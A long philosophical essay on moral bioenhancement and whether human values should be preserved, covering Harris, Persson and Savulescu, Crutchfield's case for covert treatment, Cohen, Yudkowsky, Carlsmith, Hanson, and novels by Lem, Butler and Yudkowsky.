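Harris's main objection applies to drugs as well as to machines. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that even God could not have made falling impossible and still left us free. He thinks our freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. "There is no virtue in doing what you must," he writes. He does not object to teaching children to imagine themselves in other people's places, or to making people better at reasoning, because this leaves them to choose for themselves.

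Persson and Savulescu reply that a drug would not threaten freedom on either of the main views of freedom. If our choices can be free even though earlier causes determine them, they can be free when one of those causes is a drug. If free choices can't have causes that determine them, a drug can only make us more inclined to do good, and we could still refuse. They add that a naturally generous woman who finds it unthinkable to rob a blind man is no less free than someone who has to talk himself out of it.

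Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "freedom to fall", which *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* says can mean either freedom of action or freedom of choice. A burglar in handcuffs can't steal, but he can still decide that he would if he could. The God Machine removes even that decision. The kindness agent need not remove either freedom, since the landlord could still choose to evict a family at Christmas and do it, though he would be less likely to want to. So Harris's objection is much stronger against the machine. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) concentrates on whether anything could count as moral enhancement if it denied people the possibility of choosing to try to be good.

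The comparison with naturally kind people is incomplete, because an official chose the landlord's character, while nobody chose the generous woman's. Sparrow thinks this makes a difference to freedom even if their brains end up exactly alike. The official can dose the landlord without giving him any reasons, whereas a teacher who tells a pupil to be fair has to be ready to say why, and could be persuaded by a good enough answer from the pupil.

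Moral improvement may be worth some loss of the landlord's freedom. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the arguments up to 2014, quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia, who says that we should not exaggerate the value of freedom, because good behaviour matters too, however free it is. That is much easier to accept when the aim is to prevent murder than when it is to prevent a rent increase. A drug that made everyone kinder would interfere with a great many people who would never have done anything worse than raise the rent.

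### Asking for volunteers

Vojin Rakić, a philosopher in Belgrade, agrees with Persson and Savulescu that people often fail to do what they believe is right, and that biological treatments might help. But he thinks the treatments should be voluntary. He argues that compulsion would take away a freedom that matters to us as moral beings, and that it is a mistake to assume humanity should survive at any cost.

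Terrorists would not volunteer for moral enhancement. But Persson and Savulescu also worry about climate change, which results from small contributions by billions of people. If half the population took a drug that made them care more about distant strangers and future generations, they might drive less and vote for higher fuel taxes, and emissions would fall even if the other half refused. Voluntary enhancement could therefore help with harms that almost everyone contributes to, but do little about harms that one person can cause.

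A government could instead require treatment only for people it considers dangerous. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* (2024) reports that some philosophers would allow forced treatment of psychopaths, partly because those who commit crimes already face punishment. This would interfere with far fewer people than treating everyone. However, it would miss the careful attacker with no criminal record, whom Persson and Savulescu most need to reach.

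### Whether to keep it secret

In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019), Parker Crutchfield argues that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it also ought to be secret. He imagines doctors giving children the treatment along with their routine vaccinations, without telling the parents or entering it in the children's health records. Only a few people would know. He also mentions delivering it through the water supply and the ventilation of public buildings.

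He assumes that the treatment is safe, effective and necessary to prevent catastrophe, and treats it as a public health measure like quarantine. Then he compares a secret programme with an open one on the values that specialists in public health ethics use:

| Value | Which programme does better | Crutchfield's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Secret | Nobody can avoid the treatment, and nobody is upset about having it |
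| Liberty | Secret | The government does not have to fine or imprison people who refuse |
| Equality and fairness | Secret | Rich people can't pay a penalty to escape it |
| Transparency | Open | People know what the government is doing |
| Trust and solidarity | Open, perhaps | Discovery of a secret programme would damage trust |

Crutchfield offers no method for ranking these values. He says that utility, liberty, equality and fairness have been more central to political philosophy, so anyone who prefers an open programme has to show that the other values matter more. His earlier argument was conditional, but in *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good*, Crutchfield (2021) argues outright that moral enhancement should be both compulsory and secret.

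His claim about liberty is the least convincing. Nobody goes to prison for refusing the secret treatment only because nobody gets the chance to refuse it. A man whose letters are secretly read by the police is no freer than a neighbour who knows that his own are read and complains.

The more serious objection is that secrecy weakens accountability. One framework Crutchfield uses requires officials to justify restrictions on liberty publicly, and he treats openness as one value to weigh against others. But the public also needs openness to check whether officials have weighed the other values correctly. If the treatment left one child in a thousand unable to feel angry at anyone who hurt her, her doctor would have no reason to suspect it, because it would not be in her records. The few people who knew about the treatment would have strong reasons to keep quiet. Secrecy therefore makes an unsafe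 treatment harder to detect, and Crutchfield's whole argument depends on the treatment being safe.

Zambrano (2019), however, in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, doubts that this is public health, and adds that respect for autonomy favours an open programme. A woman who knows where her new generosity came from can at least ask herself whether she agrees with it. *Why Public Health Is Not About Public Goods* (2025) discusses an imagined drug, similar to the hormone oxytocin, that is added to people's water and makes them less hostile to other social groups. The drug would benefit everyone by medical means, but the article suggests there are good reasons not to call the programme public health.

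Crutchfield accepts that some readers will use his argument to reject compulsory enhancement. If they agree that compulsory enhancement would have to be secret, but find secret enhancement intolerable, they should conclude that enhancement must be voluntary or that nobody should attempt it.

### What drugs have done so far

In 2010 the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and her colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin in the brain. They then asked the volunteers about moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one man in front of a train to save five others. People on citalopram were less willing to accept this kind of direct harm than people on a placebo.

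It is not clear that the volunteers had become morally better, since a utilitarian would object that they were now more likely to let five people die. Harris and his colleague Sarah Chan suggested that the drug might make people morally worse, because someone with a stronger aversion to harming others might not have tackled the bomber on Schuringa's plane. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the volunteers only answered questions about imaginary harm to innocent people. Nobody on the plane thought it would be wrong to stop the bomber, and the other passengers held back simply because they were afraid.

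*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with real consequences. Volunteers chose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer, and the shocks went either to themselves or to a stranger. Most people give up more money to spare a stranger than to spare themselves. Citalopram made volunteers more reluctant to cause pain to either, while levodopa, which increases dopamine, reduced their extra concern for the stranger.

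So an existing drug can change how much people will pay to avoid hurting somebody, at least briefly in a laboratory. But citalopram had a similar effect when the volunteers themselves would receive the shocks, so it may have made them more averse to harm in general rather than more altruistic. That fits a hypothesis described in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (2013), that serotonin makes people hold back when they expect something bad. A drug like that might restrain an impulsive attacker, but Persson and Savulescu also want people to do more for distant strangers, which requires more than restraint.

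Other methods have similar limits. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (2017) concludes that brain stimulation is likely to affect only particular capacities, and not always for the better. Greater empathy, for example, may make people kinder to their own group but harsher in retaliating against outsiders. Persson and Savulescu think favouring our own group is a large part of the problem, so a treatment that increases empathy could make it worse.

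Philosophers still mostly discuss treatments that do not exist. *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science* (2025), an analysis of citations in bioethics journals, found that the most prominent papers in its main enhancement topic concerned speculative possibilities rather than existing technologies. Interest has also spread to psychedelic drugs, and *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (2025) sets out a plan for reviewing the ethical arguments about using them for moral improvement. In *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*, Cherry and Fan (2026) put "morally improved" in quotation marks when they discuss plans to engineer people's choices. The quotation marks are reasonable, because the people who answered Crockett's train dilemma disagreed about which answer was moral.

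### Lem's *Return from the Stars*

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem explored the possible drawbacks of an effective treatment in his 1961 novel *Return from the Stars*. Hal Bregg, an astronaut, comes home from a voyage that lasted ten years for him and more than a century on Earth. While he was away, governments began giving every child a treatment called betrization, which removes the capacity for violence. Treated people can imagine killing somebody, but the thought revolts them so much that they can't do it.

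War and murder have disappeared, along with the appetite for risk. Cars have devices that prevent injury in a crash, robots do the dangerous work, and hardly anybody sees the point of flying to the stars. Bregg lost friends on his expedition, which most people regard as an adventure from a more brutal age. These gentle, comfortable people are afraid of him.

Lem invented a treatment that removes both aggression and courage, so his story doesn't show that the two depend on the same part of our nature in real people. But it does make Harris and Chan's worry about Schuringa more specific. Schuringa had to be willing to use force and risk his own life, and a treated passenger would be willing to do neither. Someone who thinks betrization gives up too much still has to say how many murders a society should accept for the sake of its explorers, when most of the victims would never have wanted to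 go to the stars.

The novel also suggests a practical problem. Bregg is mostly a decent man, but one violent person who had escaped the treatment could do almost anything to people who can't bring themselves to hit him. The more thoroughly a treatment removes the capacity for violence, the more dangerous each exception becomes. A society that adopted it would need either to treat everyone or to keep some people untreated as guards, whom it would then have to trust.

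## The case for keeping human values as they are

Lem's treated people are gentle and safe. A reader may be unable to show that any of them is worse off than Bregg, yet still think they should have kept the old human character, faults included. This preference could be mere dislike of change, but some philosophers have defended it without assuming that human values are the best possible ones.

### Cohen on keeping what is valuable

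The Oxford political philosopher G. A. Cohen usually supported radical change, but late in his life he defended a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something of greater value could replace them (*Rescuing conservatism*, 2011). He was arguing against people who care about a statue only for how beautiful it is, and who would therefore exchange it for any more beautiful one.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could make an even more beautiful statue of Eve, but only by destroying *David* and reusing its rare material. If *David* is worth 100 and *Eve* would be worth 105, someone who cares only about the total value would make the exchange. Cohen would keep *David*. His bias towards existing valuable things is not absolute, so he might accept the exchange if *Eve*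 were worth 1,000, but he thought we should still lament the loss of *David*.

Cohen distinguished two ways in which a thing can matter beyond the amount of value in it. It has *particular value* if it matters as the particular valuable thing it is, regardless of who owns or loves it, and *personal value* if it matters because of its relation to someone. For example, a woman might refuse to exchange her ordinary wedding dress for a finer one because hers is the one she wore.

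Human nature could be worth keeping both for its own value and for our relation to it. A visitor from another galaxy might think human beings are a valuable kind of creature and be sorry to see a slightly better kind replace them. We have a further reason to be sorry, because these creatures are our parents and children. Cohen considered a genetic change that would eliminate envy, and said he would not want to remove all our bad features, partly because they are "part of the package" that we cherish. He also imagined a man steadily replacing defective parts of his body, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones. He called this "ghastly" and thought most people's reaction shows that everybody is conservative to some degree.

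Pugh and colleagues doubt that this amounts to a general objection to changing people. Suppose Michelangelo finishes a sculpture, *Eve*, in the morning and wants to break it up that afternoon to make something better. Few of us would mind much, although *Eve* already exists and is valuable. They conclude that a shared history matters more than mere existence. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, adds that a consequentialist can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value.

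Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, thinks Cohen's principle covers too much. A pleasant sensation is an existing thing of value, but nobody has a reason to keep it when a slightly more pleasant one is available. Nebel would say instead that we should preserve people, and anything else that matters for its own sake, because being preserved is good *for them*. This is a strong reason not to kill the ruthless landlord and replace him with a kinder man. But a landlord who drinks the kindness agent still exists, so if the change is good for him, Nebel's principle is no reason against it.

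So Cohen's argument is strongest when a change would bring only a small gain. It could justify refusing a treatment that made everybody 1% nicer, but hardly leaving someone in lifelong agony because agony has always been part of human life.

### Yudkowsky on the fragility of value

Cohen would keep human values even if the values that replaced them were somewhat better. Yudkowsky thinks the replacements would very probably be far worse. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that human values have many parts, and that losing even one could make the future almost worthless.

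Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a mind with nearly all our values but no sense of boredom, which finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. Another mind wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but does not care whether it has. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. He claimed that more than one such loss would be this bad, though not that every loss would be. *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness among the most important human qualities.

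Whether losing one value can empty a future depends on how values combine. Suppose a future scores 10 each for happiness, variety and contact with reality:

| | If the values add up | If they multiply |
|---|---|---|
| All three at 10 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Variety falls to 5 | 25 | 500 |
| Variety falls to 0 | 20 | 0 |

Yudkowsky needs something like the right-hand column to be true. That is plausible for consciousness, because happiness requires someone to feel it, but much less plausible for contact with reality. Over half the students who judged Weijers's first Boris case chose the machine for him, which would be a strange choice if life in it were worth nothing.

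Yudkowsky did not want to freeze human values either. He said he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he could not imagine, but he thought it would not come about by itself. Anyone who changes human values for the better needs a standard of improvement, and the only one we have is in our own brains. If a change destroys that standard, nobody will be left who wants to repair the damage. This is a good argument against careless change, but a chemist who checks each version of the kindness agent against what she now cares about is arguably doing what Yudkowsky recommends.

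### Carlsmith's question about other people

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines how small a difference in values would be enough to ruin the future. He cites Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples of "slightly different" values are of a rather specific kind. A mind with no boredom at all, for example, has lost a whole value, which is more than a small adjustment.

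The general argument for fragility relies on extreme optimisation, in which a very powerful agent searches an enormous range of options for whatever scores highest by its own values. A planner with ordinary powers who wants people to have pleasure, but does not care about variety, will still arrange varied lives for them because people tire of hearing the same concert. If he can rewrite their brains, he will remove the tiredness and play the best concert for ever. Acting on his values leads to nearly the same result as acting on ours only while his options are limited.

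Carlsmith does not think this argument is conclusive, and says its defenders need to explain much better when and why the two sets of values diverge. The argument also has little force against modest changes to people who go on living ordinary lives, such as making a landlord care slightly less about money, because these people don't have the power to rearrange the galaxy.

His more awkward question is whether the argument also condemns other human beings. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of a perfect experience, or with a world of experience machines. By Yudkowsky's standard, their values would ruin the future. Classical and negative utilitarians think in very similar ways, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would empty it. Even two classical utilitarians with slightly different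 ideas of perfect happiness might each regard the other's universe as a waste. Reading a book or falling in love also changes a person's values slightly, so by the same standard people would have to distrust their own later selves.

Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do much better with such power than the argument implies. Yudkowsky's defenders could reply that people would agree if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith answers that this is a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended.

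Someone who thinks small differences in values are disastrous therefore has no reason to protect *human* values in general, since most people's values differ from hers. If she considers those differences tolerable, she must also accept some small alterations to human values. She can still oppose removing boredom or sympathy altogether, and this narrower claim is much easier to believe.

### Grief and attachment

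Even if a trait is bad in itself, removing it may damage something good. Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how our other values would change if we eliminated a single emotion. For example, a nurse who envies a colleague's higher pay for the same work may also be noticing that the difference is unfair. It isn't obvious that a treatment could remove the envy without also making the nurse less likely to notice unfairness.

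One possible connection between grief and attachment is that they depend on the same mechanisms in the brain, so that a drug for one dulls the other. Experiments could test this, and better chemistry might make it possible to dull one without the other. In Crockett's experiment, levodopa reduced volunteers' extra concern for a stranger's pain, which is a small piece of evidence that such side effects happen.

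The other possibility is that the capacity to grieve is part of attachment, as the case of the contented father at his daughter's bedside suggests. If so, no drug can remove that capacity and leave attachment intact. But this applies only to losing the capacity completely. A man who grieves for one year instead of five, or who can sleep during the first month, plainly loved his wife.

Both versions make Cohen's view more persuasive. Suffering is not itself valuable, so a bias towards keeping valuable things protects suffering only if it is part of something valuable.

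### The reversal test

A critic may suspect that all these reasons are excuses for preferring what we are used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey in which California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with very reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that another group was getting. In that other group, 58.3% preferred to keep their own service, and 5.8% wanted the more reliable one.

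Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect this bias in judgements about consequences:

1. Someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would make things worse.
2. Ask her whether changing it in the opposite direction would also make things worse.
3. If she says yes, she has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side.
4. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

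Bostrom and Ord applied the reversal test to intelligence, but they say it also works for emotional wellbeing. Suppose a treatment would make everybody's bereavements and illnesses hurt a little less, and a critic thinks this would make the world worse. Hardly anyone would say the world would be better if they hurt a little more. If the critic agrees, she is claiming that *W*(*s*), how good things are when people suffer to degree *s*, has a peak at exactly the current level of suffering. Most points on a curve are not peaks, so she needs to give a reason to think this one is.

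She might appeal to evolution. This has some force for the pain of touching a hot stove, but as Bostrom and Ord put it, "Evolution doesn't care about human happiness." She might say that the change itself would be burdensome, but the burden comes once and the benefit lasts. She might say it is risky, which is reasonable if the likely losses exceed the likely gains, though unexpected effects can also be good. She might say that we owe nothing to happier people who do not yet exist, but the treatment would benefit people who are already alive.

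The test is weaker against abolishing suffering altogether. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that it is less conclusive about very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to include an optimal level. Someone who says that people would be better off suffering somewhat less than they do now, but worse off if they could not suffer at all, passes the test but is no longer defending the present level.

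### Putting the suffering back

Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* begins with a poison that gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's intelligence. People take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison disappears, so everybody becomes cleverer than people were before the poisoning. Nobody would pour the poison back, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for the treatment even if there had never been any poison.

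The same story works for suffering, with invented numbers:

| What happens | Level of suffering |
|---|---|
| Before the contamination | 50 |
| A chemical in the water makes every loss hurt more | 60 |
| A permanent treatment offsets it | 50 |
| The chemical disappears | 40 |
| Somebody puts the chemical back | 50 |

Most of us would accept the treatment in the third row and oppose the plan in the last row. But then we seem to think that 40 is better than 50, and we should have favoured the treatment from the start.

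But part of our horror at the last row may come from the fact that putting a chemical in people's water to make them suffer is an assault. We could object to that even if we thought a level of 50 was slightly better for them. Bostrom and Ord accept that the two situations may differ in ways unrelated to consequences. It is fairer to ask whether we would be sorry that the chemical had gone, and at a level of 40 we probably would not be.

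Bostrom and Ord also consider repeating the story. After five rounds the level would be 0, and they would ask where in the series somebody should have stopped. A person who believes that love includes fear and grief would stop when parents no longer worried about a sick child, and she might well want to restore that capacity once it had gone. The double reversal test is therefore a good argument for reducing suffering but not for ending it.

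Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook one way of answering the reversal test, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose. Cohen can avoid the test altogether because he never claimed that our present level of suffering is the best one. He can admit that a level of 40 is better than one of 50 and still say that we have some reason to keep human nature as it is.

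He can also resist the double reversal, because he can consistently oppose both the original treatment and undoing it later. He refuses the treatment because it would replace an existing valuable thing. Once the chemical has gone, people who suffer less are the existing valuable thing, so he has no reason to change them back.

But this consistency means that Cohen's principle can also protect unwelcome changes once they have happened. Nebel imagines that All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, has become a Christian rock record label but could still be changed back. Cohen would surely have wanted to change it back, but his principle favours whatever exists now, provided it has some value. Likewise, if a government altered everybody's character, his principle would then favour keeping the new characters. Personal value might help, since people could remain attached to what they used to be, but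 a thorough enough alteration would remove that attachment too.

### Hanson on changing values

The American economist Robin Hanson objects that nobody can keep human values as they are, because they have always changed. He argues that the changes over the centuries have been enormous and came mainly from competition, chance and new technology, and only occasionally from people reasoning their way to better values. He expects this to continue with or without AI. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) is a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI. As Carlsmith presents the dispute, Yudkowsky thinks AIs can't be trusted with the future because their values will differ too much from ours, and Hanson answers that the same is true of our descendants.

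Suppose each generation replaces a tenth of the values it inherits. About 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the original values would remain after ten generations, and about 12% after twenty. A single treatment that altered a tenth of everyone's values would change no more than one generation of this drift does.

Hanson is right that leaving people alone will not preserve their values. A government that wanted to preserve them would have to stop children from disagreeing with their parents, itself a huge imposition. The choice is between kinds of change, and which kinds are legitimate is a separate question.

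Past drift doesn't show that imposed change is acceptable, though. People have always died of infections, but that doesn't justify infecting anyone. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, a reply to Hanson, points out that earlier people would not have endorsed the loss of their values. We judge the drift by the values it gave us, so we would probably think it turned out well wherever it had led. Someone alarmed by the prospect of further drift could also conclude, contrary to Hanson, that we should try to guide it more.

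Conquerors and schools imposed many past changes in values, but change was usually slow and uneven, and people who disliked the new values could argue against them or raise their children differently. An agent in the water would differ by changing everyone at once, in a direction that a few officials had chosen.

Past drift in values also took place among people with much the same biology. The *Iliad* comes from a society that kept slaves and admired raiding, and modern readers reject both, but they still understand why Achilles weeps for Patroclus. Sympathy, boredom and grief have lasted through every change of religion and government so far. A treatment that alters the biology behind these feelings could remove them, so humanity's survival through centuries of changing values is weak evidence that such a treatment would be safe.

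## Stories in which kinder beings remake humanity

Critics of any plan to alter people's character can suspect the planners of cruelty or self-interest. Three works of fiction weaken that suspicion by making the planners beings who are gentler than most humans and sincerely want to help.

### Butler's *Dawn*

In Octavia Butler's novel *Dawn* (1987), a nuclear war has killed almost everyone. An alien species called the Oankali rescues the survivors, heals them and keeps them asleep for most of the next 250 years while the Earth recovers. When a woman named Lilith Iyapo wakes, an Oankali tells her that humans are both intelligent and hierarchical, a fatal combination because their intelligence serves their older drive to dominate one another. The Oankali expect humans to destroy themselves again if left alone, so they plan to interbreed with them. They have made the survivors unable to have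 children without Oankali help.

This is close to Persson and Savulescu's case for compulsory moral enhancement, except that in the novel the catastrophe has already happened. That makes the danger harder to dismiss, although one war doesn't prove that another is certain. The Oankali also have something to gain, since their species lives by trading genes with others.

The Oankali mostly leave living adults' personalities alone, but they allow no more fully human children. Nobody can ask the unborn for consent, so the people with grounds for complaint are the adults, who must choose between having mixed-species children and having none. The Oankali could have saved their lives without making them infertile. In the sequel, *Adulthood Rites* (1988), a part-human child persuades the Oankali to restore the fertility of people who refuse to interbreed and let them settle on Mars.

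The Oankali can also sense what is happening in a human body, and they use this to explain away refusals. One of them, Nikanj, wants a sexual bond with Lilith and her lover Joseph. When Joseph says no, Nikanj tells him that his body has given a different answer. At the end of the book, Nikanj makes Lilith pregnant without asking her, then tells her she was ready for a child but could never have said so. Mill's argument that outsiders know too little is weak here, because Nikanj may well understand Lilith's desires better than she does. But wanting something is different from agreeing to it. A recovering alcoholic may badly want the drink he is refusing, but a host who forces him to drink it has not respected his wishes.

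### The Babyeaters and the Superhappies

In Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), the humans also want to remake another species. Yudkowsky says he wrote it partly to illustrate points about naturalistic metaethics, which tries to explain what moral words mean without assuming anything exists beyond the natural world.

Humans in the story have abolished war and live for centuries. A research ship visits an exploding star and meets a crystalline species that the crew call the Babyeaters. According to *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the opening chapter, a Babyeater parent may have a hundred children, of whom about one survives. The adults eat the rest, who are old enough to talk and beg them to stop. The crew later learn that a swallowed child's brain takes about a month to die.

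The custom began when the Babyeaters' ancestors became farmers who could not feed all their young. Tribes that ate most of their children raised stronger survivors and punished parents who spared their own. The emotions behind that punishment later became the basis of honour and friendship, so the Babyeaters' word for "good" literally means eating children. They love their children and regard overcoming that love as a sacred sacrifice. They could now alter themselves to have one child each, but they refuse.

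In other respects the Babyeaters are admirable. They have not fought a war for centuries, they leave their ship undefended as a sign of goodwill, and they compose a long poem to persuade the humans to eat their own children. The poem convinces nobody on the human ship, and the crew do not expect a human reply to convince the Babyeaters. On the view the story illustrates, the Babyeaters are pursuing something other than what is good, rather than being mistaken about what is good, and they could know every fact that humans know and still pursue it.

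A third species then arrives. They call themselves the Super Happy People, and readers usually call them the Superhappies. They don't lie, and they exchange thoughts and feelings through sex. They have abolished bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic unhappiness among themselves. Because they feel whatever others feel, human suffering hurts them, and they ask humanity to end it.

Akon, who commands the human ship, first argues that the Superhappies accept pain when they sympathise with others, so they too must think some pain is worth having. Their spokeswoman, the Lady 3rd, answers that they simply have a general capacity to feel what others feel, and never expected to meet star travellers who had kept their suffering. If they met a species they could not repair, they would edit out the shared pain and keep an urge to help. Akon then says that humans chose to live this way. She answers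 that human children did not, and that a child with a broken finger doesn't think about the meaning of pain and only wants it to stop.

### How the two interventions mirror each other

Before the Superhappies arrived, the crew had been arguing about how to save the Babyeater children. Their best plan was to ask whether Superhappy technology could alter the children's minds. As they admit, the same reasoning applies to them:

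| | Humans on the Babyeaters | Superhappies on humans |
|---|---|---|
| **What they can't accept** | Parents eat children who beg to live | Adults let children feel pain that technology could abolish |
| **How the adults defend it** | The sacrifice is the centre of a good life | Some pain belongs to a good life |
| **What the children want** | To escape | For the pain to stop |
| **The proposed remedy** | Alter the children so that they never want to eat their own, and sterilise or imprison the adults | Remove pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble from everyone |
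| **What they offer in return** | Nothing | Changes to their own values |

A human who wants to intervene in Babyeater society needs a reason why the Superhappies may not intervene in human society. She can't appeal to a species' right to live by its own values, because she has denied that right to the Babyeaters.

She could point out that most human children grow up, and many of them conclude that they would not want a life without any pain, whereas about 99 in 100 Babyeater children are eaten before they can reach any conclusion. Stopping the parents is ordinary protection of one person from another, which Mill would allow. This justifies rescuing the children, but it doesn't obviously justify altering their values afterwards. The crew consider doing so because the rescued children would otherwise grow up wanting to eat their own children.

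The argument about children also doesn't justify everything the Superhappies propose. When the story first appeared, one reader suggested that humans could be born with pain switched off and switch it on later if they wanted to. This would spare children the pain they want to stop and still let adults decide for themselves. The Lady 3rd never explains why adults who have thought about pain and want to keep it must lose it.

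### The bargain

The Superhappies could simply impose their own values, since they are far more advanced than either of the other species. The Lady 3rd instead proposes that all three should change:

| | Gives up | Takes on |
|---|---|---|
| **Babyeaters** | Eating conscious children, and the capacity for pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble | Children who flee and protest but are not conscious until after the age at which adults eat them |
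| **Humans** | The capacity for pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble | Extra infants, most of whom they eat before the infants become conscious, and the Superhappies' way of sharing feelings |
| **Superhappies** | Their preference for simple pleasures | The same extra infants, a sense of humour, more complex pleasures and art that humans enjoy |

Akon notices that this is more generous than anything the humans had planned for the Babyeaters. He also suspects that the Superhappies would have offered the same terms if they had been the weaker side.

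When the Babyeaters reject the offer, the Superhappies destroy their undefended ship and prepare to change the whole species by force. One reader asked how the Superhappies could call the bargain fair when they had written it themselves and the Babyeaters had turned it down. The bargain resembles a compulsory purchase, in which the government takes a house and pays a price it has set. The owner is better off than if she had received nothing, but she has not agreed to sell.

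The Lady 3rd's idea of human consent is just as odd. When Akon warns her that he can't speak for all humankind, she replies that if he is a fairly typical decision-maker, his choice is good evidence of what others would choose. She may be right, but correctly predicting people's choices doesn't amount to getting their consent.

### Two endings

In the first of Yudkowsky's two endings, Akon accepts. A quarter of his crew kill themselves, and on Earth many parents kill their children and then themselves. The government hides the bodies because the Superhappies would prevent the deaths if they knew. Akon fears becoming somebody else, though he can't see why anyone would consider death a smaller change. When the ships arrive, he pinches his arm hard, feels pain for the last time and cries. In the last line, he lives happily ever after.

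In the second ending, the Confessor, an officer who guards the crew's sanity and has sworn never to take command, knocks Akon unconscious. He knows that Akon is sane, but acts because Akon would keep his promise to the Superhappies. The crew have discovered how to make a star explode. Destroying the star where they met the aliens would stop the Superhappies from reaching humanity, but also from reaching the Babyeaters, whose children would go on dying. The crew instead destroy the star of Huygens, a human colony of 15 billion people that links the aliens to the rest of humanity. This keeps the Superhappies from reaching Earth while still letting them save the Babyeater children.

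The crew give Huygens three hours and forty-one minutes, too little time to evacuate even a tenth of its children. Its president demands nine hours and threatens to destroy the ship, but her own Confessor knocks her out. The pilot's last message to humanity is "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

People who object to imposing things without consent can object to the second ending too. The 15 billion inhabitants of Huygens never agreed to die, and the crew hid their reasons from nearly all of them. Kant or Feinberg could condemn the Superhappies and the crew equally. The crew's decision makes sense only to someone who thinks keeping human values is worth an enormous number of human lives.

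The values the humans are keeping are not quite ours, either. The Confessor, who is more than 500 years old, tells Akon that younger generations have legalised non-consensual sex. People his age were so horrified that they came close to attempting a coup. Akon finds their horror quaint and can't imagine what harm the change could have done. Most readers will side with the Confessor's generation, and may then wonder whether the humans have preserved what mattered. The change is a good illustration of Hanson's claim that human values will drift whatever we do.

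### Why many readers would have accepted

Yudkowsky describes the novella as "widely popular and widely criticized". Many readers who discussed it online preferred the first ending, mostly because they thought the deaths on Huygens were far worse than altering humanity. They would not mind eating infants who had never been conscious, as long as their feelings about it changed too. Some wanted the Superhappies' way of sharing feelings, and one wanted the Superhappies' technology to defend against any other species humanity might meet.

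Whether the deaths are worse than the alteration depends on how bad the alteration is and how many people would undergo it. Suppose it takes away a fraction *f* of the value of each person's life, and *N* is the number of humans alive, including those on Huygens. Destroying Huygens does less harm only if *f* × *N* is greater than 15 billion. If the alteration takes away 1% of that value, *N* would have to be more than 1.5 trillion, and if it takes away half, more than 30 billion. The story doesn't include a figure for the total human population.

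One reader pointed out that accepting the alteration kills people as well. If a quarter of humanity committed suicide, as a quarter of the crew did, and the population were above 60 billion, acceptance would cause more deaths than the explosion. But those deaths come from people's fear of the alteration, and a slower or better explained offer might have prevented many of them.

The president's Confessor also counts future people. If *f* is above zero and enough people will live in the future, the loss from altering them all will eventually exceed 15 billion lives. A hedonist will answer that *f* is below zero because the altered people are happier, in which case counting future people strengthens the case for acceptance. The argument therefore depends on whether the alteration makes people's lives worse at all.

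All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* argues that the story gives little reason to think so. The Superhappies have friends, invent things and explore, and they came to the exploding star out of the same curiosity as the humans, so the usual complaints about wireheading don't apply to them. The analysis is right about wireheading, but it doesn't address the complaint about the father who sits contentedly at his sick daughter's bedside. The Lady 3rd says that her people would, if necessary, replace shared pain with an urge to help. A father altered this way would help his daughter without being afraid for her. The story doesn't settle whether that is a loss, which is the same question that divided the pluralist from the hedonist over the water supply.

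Other readers thought the explosion, which killed 15 billion people, would only delay the Superhappies, who would find another route. Yudkowsky replied that routes between stars in the story have nothing to do with ordinary distance, so the Superhappies would be exceedingly unlikely to find humanity again. A reader answered that an exponentially growing species would soon overcome almost any odds.

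Yudkowsky also said that he had made the Superhappies "as nice as an alien species can possibly get" while still irrevocably opposed to human values. He noticed that some readers agreed with them and wondered how that would turn out in real life. But those readers are human, and if many people would accept the bargain after thinking about it, we return to Carlsmith's question, because it is unclear whether the Superhappies oppose *human* values or just Yudkowsky's.

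The best argument against accepting is that the Superhappies intend to compromise with every species they meet. One reader worried that this would dilute everyone's values into nothing. If each new compromise gave the newcomers as much weight as the whole existing alliance, the human share would halve every time, and after five more species it would be about 3% of what it was. Someone could therefore consider this bargain harmless and still refuse to join an alliance that makes such bargains with everyone.

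### The missing cost

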